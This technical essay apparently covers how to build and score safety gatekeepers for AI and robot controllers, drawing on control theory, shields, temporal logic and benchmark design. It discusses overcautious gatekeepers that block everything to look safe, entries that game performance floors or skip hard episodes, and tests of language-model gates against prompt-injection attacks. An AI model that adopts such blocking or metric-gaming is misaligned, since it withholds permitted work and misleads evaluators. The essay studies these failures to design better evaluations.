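Control engineers encountered the problem of trivially safe inaction when they tried to design controllers automatically for factories and traffic systems. In supervisory control theory, a system produces a sequence of events, such as "machine 2 starts" or "machine 2 breaks down". A supervisor can disable some events, such as a start, but not others, such as a breakdown. It must keep every possible sequence within a specification. According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie,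 2018), disabling every event that can be disabled would often solve the problem trivially. The theory therefore requires a supervisor to be maximally permissive, meaning that it allows as much behaviour as the specification permits.

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a puzzle in which a cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, some for the cat and some for the mouse. A supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. Shutting every door it can would meet both requirements, because neither animal would ever leave its starting room. Ramadge and Wonham rule this out by also requiring "the greatest possible freedom of movement".

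In their solution, either animal may leave first. If the cat does, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse does, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse use the rooms from which it can get back.

This problem has a single most permissive solution. If a supervisor can achieve each of two acceptable sets of behaviours, it can also achieve the two combined, so combining all such sets gives the largest. Contest organisers could use this solution as a reference gatekeeper and compare each entry with it. But if the supervisor does not see every event, there may instead be several supervisors that cannot safely permit anything more, each permitting something that another forbids. In a contest where gatekeepers see only camera images, two very different entries could both be as permissive as safety allows.

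Researchers in reinforcement learning call a similar component a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues, shows how to build one automatically from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. In all the experiments, controllers with a shield performed at least as well as those without, and most learned better. The main drawback is that someone must first supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

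*Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as minimally interfering, meaning they step in if and only if the system would otherwise surely violate the specification. The "only if" rules out Block-all. But read literally, "surely" sets a different threshold from the one Oh and colleagues use. An action with a 10% chance of leading to an unavoidable crash would not surely cause a violation, but a perfect safety filter would block it. Organisers have to define which actions count as safe before they can judge whether a gatekeeper wrongly blocked one.

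### Whether anyone can compute a perfect gatekeeper

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that some perfect gatekeepers are impossible. They consider AI agents that can write and run programs, with a guardrail that decides whether each program may run. The guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones, so completeness corresponds to transparency. They define danger by what a program computes, regardless of how its code is written. For any such definition that covers some programs but not all, no algorithmic guardrail can be both sound and complete.

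The reason is closely related to the halting problem. A program that runs another program, X, and then deletes a company's records is dangerous only if X finishes. A guardrail that judged all such programs correctly could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

Simple lists do not avoid the problem. Infinitely many programs do the same dangerous thing, so a finite list of forbidden programs always leaves some out. A list of approved tools fails if it includes an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives, because the agent can pass the interpreter a dangerous program as data.

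A guardrail for arbitrary programs must therefore make mistakes, but the theorem does not fix the number. A guardrail that blocked every program it could not analyse within a second would be sound if its analysis was correct, and it might still pass nearly all the harmless programs that people write. Block-all makes far more mistakes than the theorem requires.

The impossibility also depends on what the gatekeeper has to judge. Ray proves that a computable gatekeeper can be both sound and transparent exactly when the rule is a safety property and an algorithm can decide whether the next action would break it. A daily cap on payments to each recipient meets this condition, because the gatekeeper can keep a running total and refuse any payment that would exceed the cap. A rule against running any program that would delete the records does not meet it. Organisers can often avoid the problem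 by having the gatekeeper check each payment or deletion just before it happens, instead of the program that might lead to it.

Limits on size and time also remove the impossibility. If programs have a maximum length and are judged only on what they do within a fixed number of steps, a guardrail can simulate them, and Franco and Gershenson show that a sound and complete one exists. Contest simulations always have such limits, but checking an agent can still take an enormous amount of computation. Suppose an agent remembers its last 20 observations and each can take ten values. A checker that can only query the agent may need to examine about 10²⁰ different memories before it can call the agent safe. At a billion per second, this would take over 3,000 years. Checkers that can read the agent's code face a PSPACE-complete problem, and computer scientists know no efficient general method for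 solving such problems.

A gatekeeper's job is easier because it judges one proposed action at a time and does not have to certify everything the controller might do. It needs to know only whether the action could take the system out of Ω*, and the organisers or entrants can compute Ω* in advance if the system is small. In supervisory control, the time needed to find the most permissive supervisor grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have nearly 10 million states.

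The number of states grows in the same way for the delivery robot. If the town is a grid of 200 by 200 squares and the robot has eight headings and five speeds, there are 1.6 million states. Adding one pedestrian, who could be on any square, raises the total to 64 billion, and adding a second raises it to about 2.6 quadrillion. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact method for continuous systems does not scale beyond six state dimensions, and their simulated car has 40 or more.

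*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) shows that if engineers describe an industrial plant in modules and follow a few easily checked rules, the descriptions already form a maximally permissive supervisor, with no further computation. For large systems without this kind of structure, engineers have to approximate and decide which mistakes to accept. Oh and colleagues, for example, accept needless blocks. Their rollout filter stops an action if its own safety policy could not bring the car to rest in time, even when a better driver could have.

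Unlike most engineers, contest organisers can choose their domain, so they can make the simulated world small enough to compute Ω* exactly and keep the result as an answer key. The contest need not be easy, because entrants would still have to work from the robot's sensors.

### Measuring the false-block rate

To measure the false-block rate, organisers must know which of the controller's proposals were safe. An answer key provides this information. Suppose Careful receives 100,000 proposals over 1,000 episodes, and the key marks 99,000 of them as safe. If Careful blocks 9,900 of those, its false-block rate is 10%. If it also blocks 990 of the 1,000 unsafe proposals, about 91% of the proposals it blocks are safe, because safe proposals are so much more common. The organisers should therefore divide the number of false blocks by the number of safe proposals, as the definition requires, and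 not by the total number of blocks.

Without a key, the organisers can use the simulator to test what a blocked action would have done. They save the state at the moment of the block, carry out the action and let a competent driver take over, then repeat this with pedestrians who move differently each time. If 300 runs pass without a collision, the organisers can be about 95% confident that the risk of a collision under that driver was below 1%, because 0.99 to the power 300 is about 0.05. A collision is harder to interpret, because a better driver might have avoided it, which would mean the action was safe and the block was wrong. Organisers who use this method will therefore tend to accept some wrongful blocks as correct.

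It also takes many simulations, but the organisers do not need to test every proposal. With a random sample of 400 safe ones, they could estimate a false-block rate of 10% to within about three percentage points.

Simulation works less well when safety depends on permission. Deleting a file may be right if the user asked for it and wrong if the request came from text hidden in an email, but the simulated outcome is the same. Ray built 123 pairs of cases that differed only in the source of the instruction. A judge that looked at the action alone could do no better than chance. A judge with 3 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as more suspicious in 56% of pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 97%. The labels in such a contest have to record who authorised what, and the gatekeepers need the same information.

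Organisers must also decide which proposals to count. Giving every gatekeeper the same recorded list makes the comparison fair, but a recording cannot show how the controller reacts to a block. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges have identical error rates. After a block, one stops safely while the other proposes a new violation, so keeping them safe takes different amounts of blocking. Counting proposals during live episodes captures these reactions, but each gatekeeper then faces different proposals. A gatekeeper that steered the robot away from every busy street would face few difficult decisions and could have a low false-block rate as a result.

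Ray also tested two gates live, with a language-model agent that attackers were trying to misdirect. Each condition had 949 episodes.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller model produced the stricter gate, which blocked more than three-quarters of all calls, yet the agent still completed 71% as many tasks as it did without a gate. With the lighter gate, the agent completed 96% as many tasks as without one, but the reduction in attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lighter gate and 22 succeeded only with it, so blocking apparently led the agent into some attacks it would otherwise have avoided. Ray recommends that anyone testing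 a gate report its miss and false-block rates at the threshold actually used, state whether the agent can see that it has been blocked, and run the same tasks with and without the gate.

The false-block rate cannot replace the performance score, because the harm from a wrongful block depends on when it happens and what follows. If an episode has 200 safe proposals and the gatekeeper wrongly blocks each with a probability of 1%, the chance of no wrongful blocks is about 13%. A robot that can try again after a block loses a few seconds, but if the rules end the episode at the first block, it fails to deliver most of its parcels. A gatekeeper that allowed everything except the final step of handing over the parcel would have a false-block rate of only 0.5% over those 200 proposals, but would deliver nothing.

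## Adding liveness requirements to safety specifications

The organisers could fail a gatekeeper that blocks only the final handover of each parcel by changing the specification to count any episode without a delivery as a violation. But many ways of writing such a requirement still let an inactive entry pass.

### Safety and liveness properties

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, was the first to distinguish safety properties, which forbid an event, from liveness properties, which require one. In one example, two processes share a buffer that holds a limited number of messages. The safety property is that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer and the second never takes one from an empty buffer. Two processes that did nothing would also have this property. Lamport's safety proof could allow executions in which only one process ever takes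 a step, but liveness proofs have to exclude them, because a process that never gets a turn cannot make anything happen.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave exact definitions of safety and liveness. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property is the set of executions that obey some rule. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to an execution in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to an execution in P.

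"The robot never hits anyone" is a safety property, so any violation shows up in a finite recording. If the robot hits someone at step 900, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The robot eventually delivers the parcel" is a liveness property, and no finite recording can show that it was violated, because even a robot that has stood still for a year could still deliver the parcel.

A liveness property can require any event, so organisers have to choose one that is worth having. "The robot eventually parks for good" is also a liveness property, and Block-all satisfies it.

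Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any property P, let P̄ be the set of executions whose every finite beginning can be extended to an execution in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L be the set of all executions except those in P̄ but not in P. An execution in both P̄ and L must be in P, so their intersection is P.

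It remains to show that L is a liveness property. Suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then be in P̄ but not in P. But any beginning of an execution in P̄ has a continuation in P, which is also in L, contradicting the assumption.

For the delivery robot, let P be "the robot never hits anyone and eventually delivers the parcel". P̄ is then "the robot never hits anyone", and L is "the robot eventually delivers the parcel or hits someone". A parked robot satisfies P̄ but violates L. A contest that scores only collisions tests P̄ but not L.

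### Systems that are safe because they never finish

A program is partially correct if it never stops with a wrong answer when given valid input. This is a safety property, and a program that never stops has it automatically. Capretta's lecture notes *Total Correctness* give the example of a "silly program" that repeats an empty instruction forever. One can prove that this program is partially correct for sorting any list or factorising any number.

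The proof uses the standard rule for loops, which requires an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every repetition. The invariant and the condition for leaving the loop must together imply the desired result. For the silly program, the invariant can be the statement "true". The condition for leaving the loop is that "true" is false, and a false statement implies anything, including the desired result.

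The remedy is to prove total correctness, which adds the liveness property that the program stops. This requires a variant, a whole number that is positive whenever the loop runs and gets smaller each time. In a program that adds up the numbers from x down to 1, the variant is x. The silly program has no variant. The robot's remaining distance to the customer could serve as a rough variant, although a detour around a crowd would temporarily increase it.

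A consensus protocol, which lets several computers agree on a value over an unreliable network, can be safe without ever producing a value. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* lists three requirements for these protocols. Agreement means that all computers output the same value, validity means that every output was some computer's input, and termination means that every computer eventually outputs something. Agreement and validity are safety properties, and a protocol in which no computer ever outputs anything satisfies both, but not termination.

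Validity excludes a different trivial protocol, in which every computer outputs 1 whatever its input. This protocol terminates and all the computers agree, but their answer is invalid when every input is 0. Always-fallback similarly acts regardless of what the controller proposes, and a delivery requirement may not exclude it, just as termination does not exclude the protocol that always outputs 1.

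### A requirement for the delivery robot

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order of events. G means "always", F means "eventually", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". A first attempt at a full specification for the delivery robot is

G ¬collision ∧ G(order → F delivered).

Read aloud, this is "there is never a collision, and whenever a customer places an order, the robot eventually makes a delivery". The second half has a gap. If ten customers place orders and the robot then delivers one parcel, each of the ten orders has a delivery after it, so the formula holds. The organisers can close the gap by numbering the parcels and requiring, for each parcel i,

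G(orderᵢ → F deliveredᵢ).

Other rules require one event to come before another. They use "until", which has a strong and a weak meaning in temporal logic. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) tested robot arms on household tasks, some of which require the robot to close a jar before lifting it. With strong until, the rule is ¬lifted U closed, which means that the robot must close the jar and must not lift it before then. With weak until, the rule is ¬lifted W closed, which also allows the robot to leave the jar open if it never lifts it. In general, a W b means (a U b) ∨ G a, where ∨ means "or".

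| What the robot does | Weak until | Strong until |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the jar, then lifts it | Pass | Pass |
| Lifts the open jar | Fail | Fail |
| Nothing | Pass | Fail |
| Closes the jar, then stops | Pass | Pass |

Peng and colleagues chose weak until. They explain in a footnote that strong until would make an idle robot count as unsafe, and that no finite beginning of a run would show the violation, since the robot might still close the jar. Their monitor labels each step as safe or as a violation, and under strong until it could not identify the step at which an idle robot broke the rule. They instead report runs in which the robot never touches a relevant object as a separate category, "vacuous-safe".

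Strong until would fail the idle robot, but it requires only that the robot close the jar. A robot that closes the jar and then stops passes under both versions, so organisers still need a separate requirement for the task itself. They also need to check the notation in any specification they reuse. For example, Peng and colleagues' published files write weak until as U, which software could easily interpret as strong until.

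### Why the requirement needs a deadline

Contest episodes are finite, and a robot that stands still for a whole episode has not yet broken a requirement to deliver "eventually". In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) note that when a required event has not happened, we may not have waited long enough. So no finite test can show that Block-all violates the formula above.

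"Eventually" is also weaker than what most people want. Suppose a robot takes one day to deliver its first parcel, two days for the second, four for the third and so on. It delivers every parcel eventually, but the thirtieth takes nearly 1.5 million years. *From Liveness to Promptness* observes that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within k steps" for some unspecified k. It introduces a "prompt" version of the operator, which requires a single limit on all the waiting times. The robot in the example breaks this requirement, but no finite test can show that it does, because the limit could be longer than the test, so organisers have to choose a specific number for the limit.

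With a deadline of 30 minutes, the requirement becomes

G(orderᵢ → F≤30 deliveredᵢ),

or "whenever a customer orders parcel i, the robot delivers it within 30 minutes". If the parcel has not arrived when the 30 minutes are up, no later delivery can repair the breach. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, the requirement has become a safety property.

In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) says this shift occurs because time keeps moving. A requirement to respond within a time limit behaves much like a safety property because the clock is certain to reach the limit. Henzinger therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as time progressing.

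The deadline lets the organisers' violation monitor check for delivery the same way it checks for collisions. It also creates an exception to the rule that blocking too much never breaks a safety property. That rule holds for monitors that can stop every event in the specification. A gatekeeper can stop the robot but not the clock, so Block-all breaks the deadline even though the deadline is formally a safety property.

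In a simulation, however, a gatekeeper may be able to keep the deadline from ever arriving. If the simulator waits for each decision before computing the next step, a gatekeeper that never answers freezes simulated time. The organisers should limit the real time for each decision and count an episode as failed if the gatekeeper exceeds the limit.

The following table shows how a deadline affects the five entries in the delivery contest. It assumes that each of the 1,000 episodes has one order and that the unguarded controller always delivers on time. An episode is clean if it has an on-time delivery and no collision. For two entries, the number of clean episodes depends on how often collisions and missed deliveries occur in the same episode.

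| Entry | Episodes without a collision | On-time deliveries | Clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-all | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-fallback | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Careful | 990 | 800 | 790 to 800 |
| Permissive | 950 | 920 | 870 to 920 |
| Allow-all | 700 | 1,000 | 700 |

The inactive entries drop from the top two places to the bottom two. But Allow-all, which has collisions in 300 episodes, now beats Always-fallback, which has none, and Permissive beats Careful despite having five times as many episodes with collisions. When an episode can only pass or fail, a late parcel counts as much as an injured pedestrian. Most organisers would reject that, so they should count safety and liveness violations separately, even if one monitor checks both.

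The ranking also depends on the length of the deadline. Suppose a three-hour deadline gave the slow fallback controller time to deliver 995 of the parcels. Always-fallback would then have 995 clean episodes, while Careful could have at most 990 because 10 of its episodes have collisions. To distinguish the two entries, the organisers need a deadline that the fallback controller usually misses but a good gatekeeper can meet. They could find one by timing the fallback controller and a competent safe driver on the same routes. If the fallback controller meets every deadline that customers care about, there is little reason to use the untrusted controller.

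### Accepting no orders

A requirement that begins with "whenever a customer places an order" holds automatically if nobody places one. Alpern and Schneider use this fact in a proof about "leads-to" properties, which require every event of one type to be followed by an event of another, and so hold in an execution where neither event ever happens.

An inactive entry can exploit this if the robot has any control over what counts as an order. Suppose the robot must press "accept" before an order becomes official. A gatekeeper that blocks this action leaves the robot with no orders and therefore no late deliveries. A common definition of availability for computer networks has a similar gap. It requires a response to every request that a working server receives, so a network counts as available even if every server has crashed.

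The organisers can prevent this by starting the clock when the customer places the order, because the gatekeeper cannot influence that event. They should also ensure that every episode contains at least one order, or Block-all will pass the episodes that have none.

### Making the assumptions fail

Few requirements are achievable in every circumstance. A robot cannot deliver a parcel if the customer's street is closed all day, so the organisers may want to write "if the street is open, the robot delivers on time". Researchers in reactive synthesis, who build controllers automatically from specifications, use the general form

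assumptions → guarantees,

where the assumptions concern the environment and the guarantees concern the system. This formula is also true when the assumptions are false, so a system can satisfy it by making them false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises the club's owners a win provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring one of the players.

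Their formal example concerns a system that receives requests and must grant each one at the next step. The specification assumes that the environment keeps making requests forever, but never makes a new request while an earlier one is waiting for a grant. If the system never grants anything, the first request waits forever. The environment then breaks the second assumption if it makes another request, and the first if it doesn't. Either way an assumption is false, so the system satisfies its specification by doing nothing.

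The delivery contest would have the same flaw if its specification assumed that customers keep ordering, but each customer ordered again only after receiving the previous parcel. Block-all would stop deliveries, so customers would stop ordering, the assumption would fail, and the late parcels would no longer count. If the specification assumed that the road is clear, a fleet of robots could also escape its deadlines by stopping in the road and blocking one another.

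GR(1), a widely used class of specifications, partly fixes this flaw. In GR(1) synthesis, a system must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The system in the example fails this test because it doesn't grant the first request at the next step, which breaks its guarantee before the environment has broken any safety assumption. But Bloem and colleagues show that the flaw returns if the guarantee is to grant each request "eventually". A system that never grants anything doesn't break this guarantee at any particular step, so the rule doesn't catch it. A deadline helps here too, because it turns the guarantee into a safety property.

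Another remedy is to change which outcomes count as good. Bloem and colleagues compare three ways of ranking them. The numbers show only the order of preference within each column.

| Outcome | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and guarantees both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumptions hold | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

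A system that does nothing and makes its assumptions fail ends up in the last row. The standard ranking rates this outcome equal to the best, while the cooperative ranking rates it the worst.

The most direct remedy is to assume only things that the system cannot prevent. *Synthesizing nonanomalous event-based controllers for liveness goals* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2013) shows that designers must model assumptions carefully to avoid anomalous controllers. Bloem and colleagues describe a sufficient check, that the environment can satisfy its assumptions whatever the system does. A synthesis tool can test this by swapping the roles of system and environment. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls such assumptions "ensurable". If a specification fails the check, a method in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) can help locate the problem by computing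 the positions from which the system can falsify the safety assumptions.

Contest organisers have an easier option because they program the environment. They can make the simulated customers keep ordering however badly the robot performs. The specification then needs no assumption about customers, so a gatekeeper has no such assumption to falsify.

### Doing the bare minimum

An entry can also do the required work and then stop. Suppose each episode has ten parcels to deliver, the specification requires at least five deliveries by the end of the day, and each delivery carries an independent 1% risk of a collision. A gatekeeper that lets the robot deliver all ten parcels has a 90.4% chance of an episode without a collision (0.99 to the power 10). One that parks the robot after the fifth delivery has a 95.1% chance. Under a pass-or-fail specification, the second gatekeeper scores higher even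 though it delivers half as many parcels.

A requirement to deliver every parcel on time rules out inaction but does not reward a robot for arriving early. It can also be impossible to meet on a busy day, and if the organisers make an exception for busy days, an entry may stop working as soon as the exception applies. Bloem and colleagues describe an air traffic system with a guarantee that covers up to 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane appears, the guarantee no longer applies, and a "work-to-rule" system might stop serving any planes at all. A better system would respond a little more slowly or turn away only the extra plane.

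Bloem and colleagues review several ways to avoid such behaviour. One is the error-resilient ranking in the table above, which always places keeping the guarantee above breaking it. Another, robust synthesis, measures how badly the system breaks its guarantees and limits this in proportion to how badly the environment breaks its assumptions. For the delivery robot, the organisers could turn the requirement into a graded performance score by counting late parcels, or minutes of lateness, so that an entry facing 101 orders still gains from delivering 100 of them.

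The same weakness appears in gatekeepers that enforce liveness. Most earlier shields for trained controllers enforced only safety. *Follow the STARs* describes one that also enforces liveness for controllers that choose actions probabilistically. The shield raises the probability of actions that make progress towards a required goal, and a parameter γ sets how strongly it does so. In the demonstration, a robot collects rewards on a grid and must keep returning to green cells. The shield guarantees that the robot will keep returning forever, but γ determines how often. With a small γ, the robot can earn almost as much reward as without the shield while rarely visiting the green cells. An operator can raise γ when a visit becomes urgent, for example when the robot's battery is low and the goal is a charging station.

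### When safety and liveness conflict

Sometimes no gatekeeper can meet both requirements. If the customer lives 3 kilometres away and the robot's top safe speed is 6 kilometres an hour, the journey takes at least 30 minutes, so a 20-minute deadline forces every entry to break one of the two rules. Researchers call such a specification unrealizable. According to *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019), synthesis tools detect this error and may return a counterexample, a pattern of inputs that makes any system fail. Organisers can run this check before publishing the rules if their simulated world is small enough.

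An unrealizable specification often lacks an assumption about the environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an algorithm that looks for an assumption that constrains only the environment and is as weak as possible. The algorithm first rules out the smallest set of environment moves that make safety impossible, such as a pedestrian jumping in front of the robot at the last moment. It then adds fairness conditions, which require some of the remaining moves to happen repeatedly if they are repeatedly possible. For instance, a crowd that could clear must sometimes do so. Finding the smallest set of fairness conditions is computationally hard, but the algorithm can find a set from which no condition can be removed.

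In other cases, the conflict comes from missing information. Gilbert and Lynch describe two groups of servers that have lost contact. A client asks a server in one group for a value that someone may have just changed in the other. The server cannot tell whether the value has changed, so it must either risk a wrong answer or wait, perhaps forever. This is the basis of the CAP theorem, which states that no web service can guarantee both correct answers and a response to every request if its network can fail. Consensus is even harder. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982) proved that when messages can take any length of time, every consensus protocol might fail to terminate, even if only one computer can be faulty.

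Engineers nevertheless build reliable services on such networks. According to Gilbert and Lynch, perhaps the most common approach is to guarantee safety whatever the network does, and to respond as quickly as conditions allow. They give the example of Chubby, which Google's systems use to coordinate with one another. Liveness is then conditional. The computers can reach a decision if fewer than half of them crash and the network eventually delivers messages on time for long enough. If up to f computers may crash, f + 2 rounds of timely messages are necessary and sufficient.

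Contest organisers can use the same approach by making safety unconditional and starting the delivery clock only when delivery is possible. For example, the robot might have to deliver within 30 minutes of the street becoming passable, provided the street stays passable. The robot must not be able to affect whether the street is passable, or a gatekeeper could stop the clock by using the robot to block the street.

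When organisers cannot specify exactly when delivery is possible, they can test it by running a competent reference controller through the same episode, with the same orders, pedestrians and road closures. This controller can have access to the simulator's true state. If it delivers safely and on time, a missed deadline counts against the entry. If it fails, the organisers can excuse the delay but still count any collision. With a weak reference controller, they would excuse too many delays, so they should use the best one they have, while bearing in mind that it may have information the entrants lack.

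A specification that excuses some failures should still give the gatekeeper a reason to try. Bloem and colleagues discuss strategies for situations where success depends on the environment's cooperation. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds whenever the other does and in at least one case where the other fails. A strategy is sensible if no other strategy dominates it. If the specification requires a delivery, Block-all never succeeds, so any gatekeeper that ever completes a safe delivery dominates it.

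A gatekeeper can also call a human when it cannot meet both requirements. Bloem and colleagues describe a method for building controllers that do this. The controller must warn the human early enough and must not ask for help unnecessarily, so it monitors the environment and raises the alarm only if a pattern that would defeat it is occurring, not merely because one is possible. Without the second condition, a gatekeeper could hand over every episode at the first step and leave the human to make all the deliveries. Organisers should therefore count requests for help and limit them to what the available operators could handle if many robots asked at once.

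## Minimum performance floors

Organisers who do not want a late parcel to count as much as an injury can exclude entries that do too little work, then rank the rest on safety alone. The minimum amount of work is called a performance floor. With an average floor, an entry gets no credit for safety if its performance score P over the whole test falls below the floor. With a per-episode floor, an episode counts as safe only if the robot also attempted the task or, in a stricter version, completed it.

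A floor of 0.50 on average performance P works well for the five entries in the delivery contest. It excludes Block-all (P = 0.00) and Always-fallback (P = 0.30). Careful then wins with a safety score S of 0.99, ahead of Permissive with 0.95 and Allow-all with 0.70.

### Entries that aim for the floor

A sixth team could beat Careful without improving on it. Its entry, Mixed, runs Careful in a random 40% of episodes and hands the rest to the fallback controller. Its scores are

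P = 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.50

S = 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.996.

Mixed wins because it has four collisions per 1,000 episodes, compared with Careful's ten. But it delivers only 500 parcels, compared with Careful's 800, and the team added only a random number generator. With a floor, the surest way to get a high S is to do exactly as much work as the floor requires, instead of doing nothing.

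A rule against random mixing would not prevent this, because honest tuning has the same result. If the makers of Careful tuned its suspicion setting for the highest S, they would now stop adjusting it only when P reached 0.50.

Skill still matters, however. Suppose that each team with an active gatekeeper mixes in the fallback controller until P is exactly 0.50.

| Gatekeeper | Share of episodes it runs | P | S |
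|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40% | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| Permissive | 32% | 0.50 | 0.984 |
| Allow-all | 29% | 0.50 | 0.914 |

The ranking now depends on the violations a gatekeeper causes per unit of performance it adds to the fallback controller's 0.30. For the unmixed gatekeeper, this ratio is (1 − S) ÷ (P − 0.30), which is 0.02 for Careful, 0.08 for Permissive and 0.43 for Allow-all. The contest still identifies Careful as the best of the three gatekeepers, but the results don't show that Careful can deliver 800 parcels.

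### Limiting violations instead

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually do the opposite, limiting violations and maximising performance. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, give the standard form:

maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where V(π) is the total reward that controller π can expect, C(π) is the total cost of violations it can expect, and d is the limit. In a gatekeeper contest, this means ranking entries on P after excluding those with too low an S.

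With a limit of S ≥ 0.99, Block-all and Always-fallback both qualify but rank below Careful, which has a P of 0.80. The organisers don't need to exclude inactive entries, because safety only determines whether an entry is ranked, and performance determines its rank.

An inactive entry can still win if the limit is too strict for the active ones. At S ≥ 0.995, only Block-all and Always-fallback qualify among the original five, and Always-fallback wins with a P of 0.30. Entrants also have a reason to use up all the violations the limit allows. At S ≥ 0.98, a team could run Careful in 75% of episodes and Permissive in the rest. This mixed entry would have a P of 0.83 and beat Careful, with twice as many collisions.

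Tomilin and colleagues' results show how much the choice of rule can matter. They trained seven safe-learning methods, and one that ignores safety, on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, making 24 settings. They called a method safe in a setting if its average cost per episode was below 25, and gave the win to the safe method with the highest reward. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 settings, so a ranking on safety alone would have put it first, but it won only two because its rewards were low. P3O won eight settings, although it was safe in only 17.

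A limit on average cost can allow dangerous episodes. A robot with a cost of zero in nine episodes and 240 in the tenth averages 24, so it would count as safe under any limit above 24.

Organisers can choose between the two forms based on which number they can justify in advance. They can limit violations if a regulator or insurer has set an acceptable collision rate, or set a performance floor if a delivery service is not worth running below a certain volume.

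### Who chooses the floor

The level of the floor can decide the contest. With the original five entries and no mixing, almost any of them can win.

| Floor on P | Winner |
|---|---|
| Above 0 and up to 0.30 | Always-fallback |
| Above 0.30 and up to 0.80 | Careful |
| Above 0.80 and up to 0.92 | Permissive |
| Above 0.92 and up to 1.00 | Allow-all |

Organisers who set the floor after seeing the results could pick the winner, so they should publish it beforehand. The floor has to be higher than the fallback controller's P, which they can measure. It also has to be low enough for a good gatekeeper to reach, which is harder to judge before anyone has built one. If a perfect gatekeeper has a P of only 0.85 because it prevents dangerous shortcuts, a floor of 0.90 would exclude it and admit only gatekeepers that let some dangerous driving through.

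Organisers can set the floor by asking the people who would use the system how much work they need from it, or by measuring how well existing operations perform, which is the standard Dalrymple's thesis set for Safeguarded AI to beat. Either method gives them a reason for the floor that does not depend on who enters the contest.

A floor also creates a cliff. An entry with a P of 0.501 keeps all its credit for safety, while one with 0.499 loses it all, although the difference is only two parcels in 1,000. Chance can cause a difference of that size. If Mixed has a 50% chance of delivering the parcel in each of 1,000 episodes, the standard deviation of its measured P is about 0.016, and it will miss the floor in about half of all tests. If its makers aimed for 0.532 instead, it would clear the floor about 98% of the time. They would run Careful in 46% of episodes, and S would fall only from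 0.996 to 0.995. Because this margin lowers S so little, the cliff is a problem mainly for teams that happen to land near the floor without having planned a margin.

### Hard episodes that nobody attempts

Mixed chooses its episodes at random, but a team that could recognise the difficult ones would do better. Suppose that Careful's ten collisions all happen in the 600 busiest episodes of the test, and that traffic does not affect delivery rates. An entry that runs Careful in the 400 quiet episodes and the fallback controller in the busy ones has a P of 0.50 and no collisions. Its average does not show that it uses the fallback controller in every episode that needed a good gatekeeper.

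The organisers could expose it by setting a separate floor for each type of episode. The entry has a P of 0.80 in quiet episodes and 0.30 in busy ones, so it would fail a floor of 0.50 on busy episodes. But teams may find distinctions that the organisers missed, such as a particular junction where Careful tends to go wrong.

Contests can reward this pattern even when nobody intends it. In the finals of the BARN Challenge, a robot-navigation contest, small wheeled robots drive through courses of cardboard boxes with a few centimetres to spare. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2024) describes the 2024 finals, in which four teams had five timed attempts at each of three courses and the best three on each course counted. The winner, LiCS-KI, completed all ten attempts on the first two courses and none on the third, which was the hardest. AIMS was the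 only team to complete the third course, which it did three times, but it finished third overall because it had only two successes on the other courses and lost a tie for second place on speed.

### Floors on each episode

A per-episode floor removes the reward for skipping episodes, because an entry gets no safety credit for the ones it skips. Two robotics contests use floors like this, although their entrants build the whole controller rather than a gatekeeper.

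The nuPlan contest tests planners, the programs that choose a driverless car's path. Each planner drives a simulated car through scenarios taken from recordings of an expert driver. According to Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, the contest's documentation, a planner scores zero for a scenario if the car covers less than 20% of the expert's progress along the route. It also scores zero for, among other things, an at-fault collision with a pedestrian or another vehicle. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) gives the general formula:

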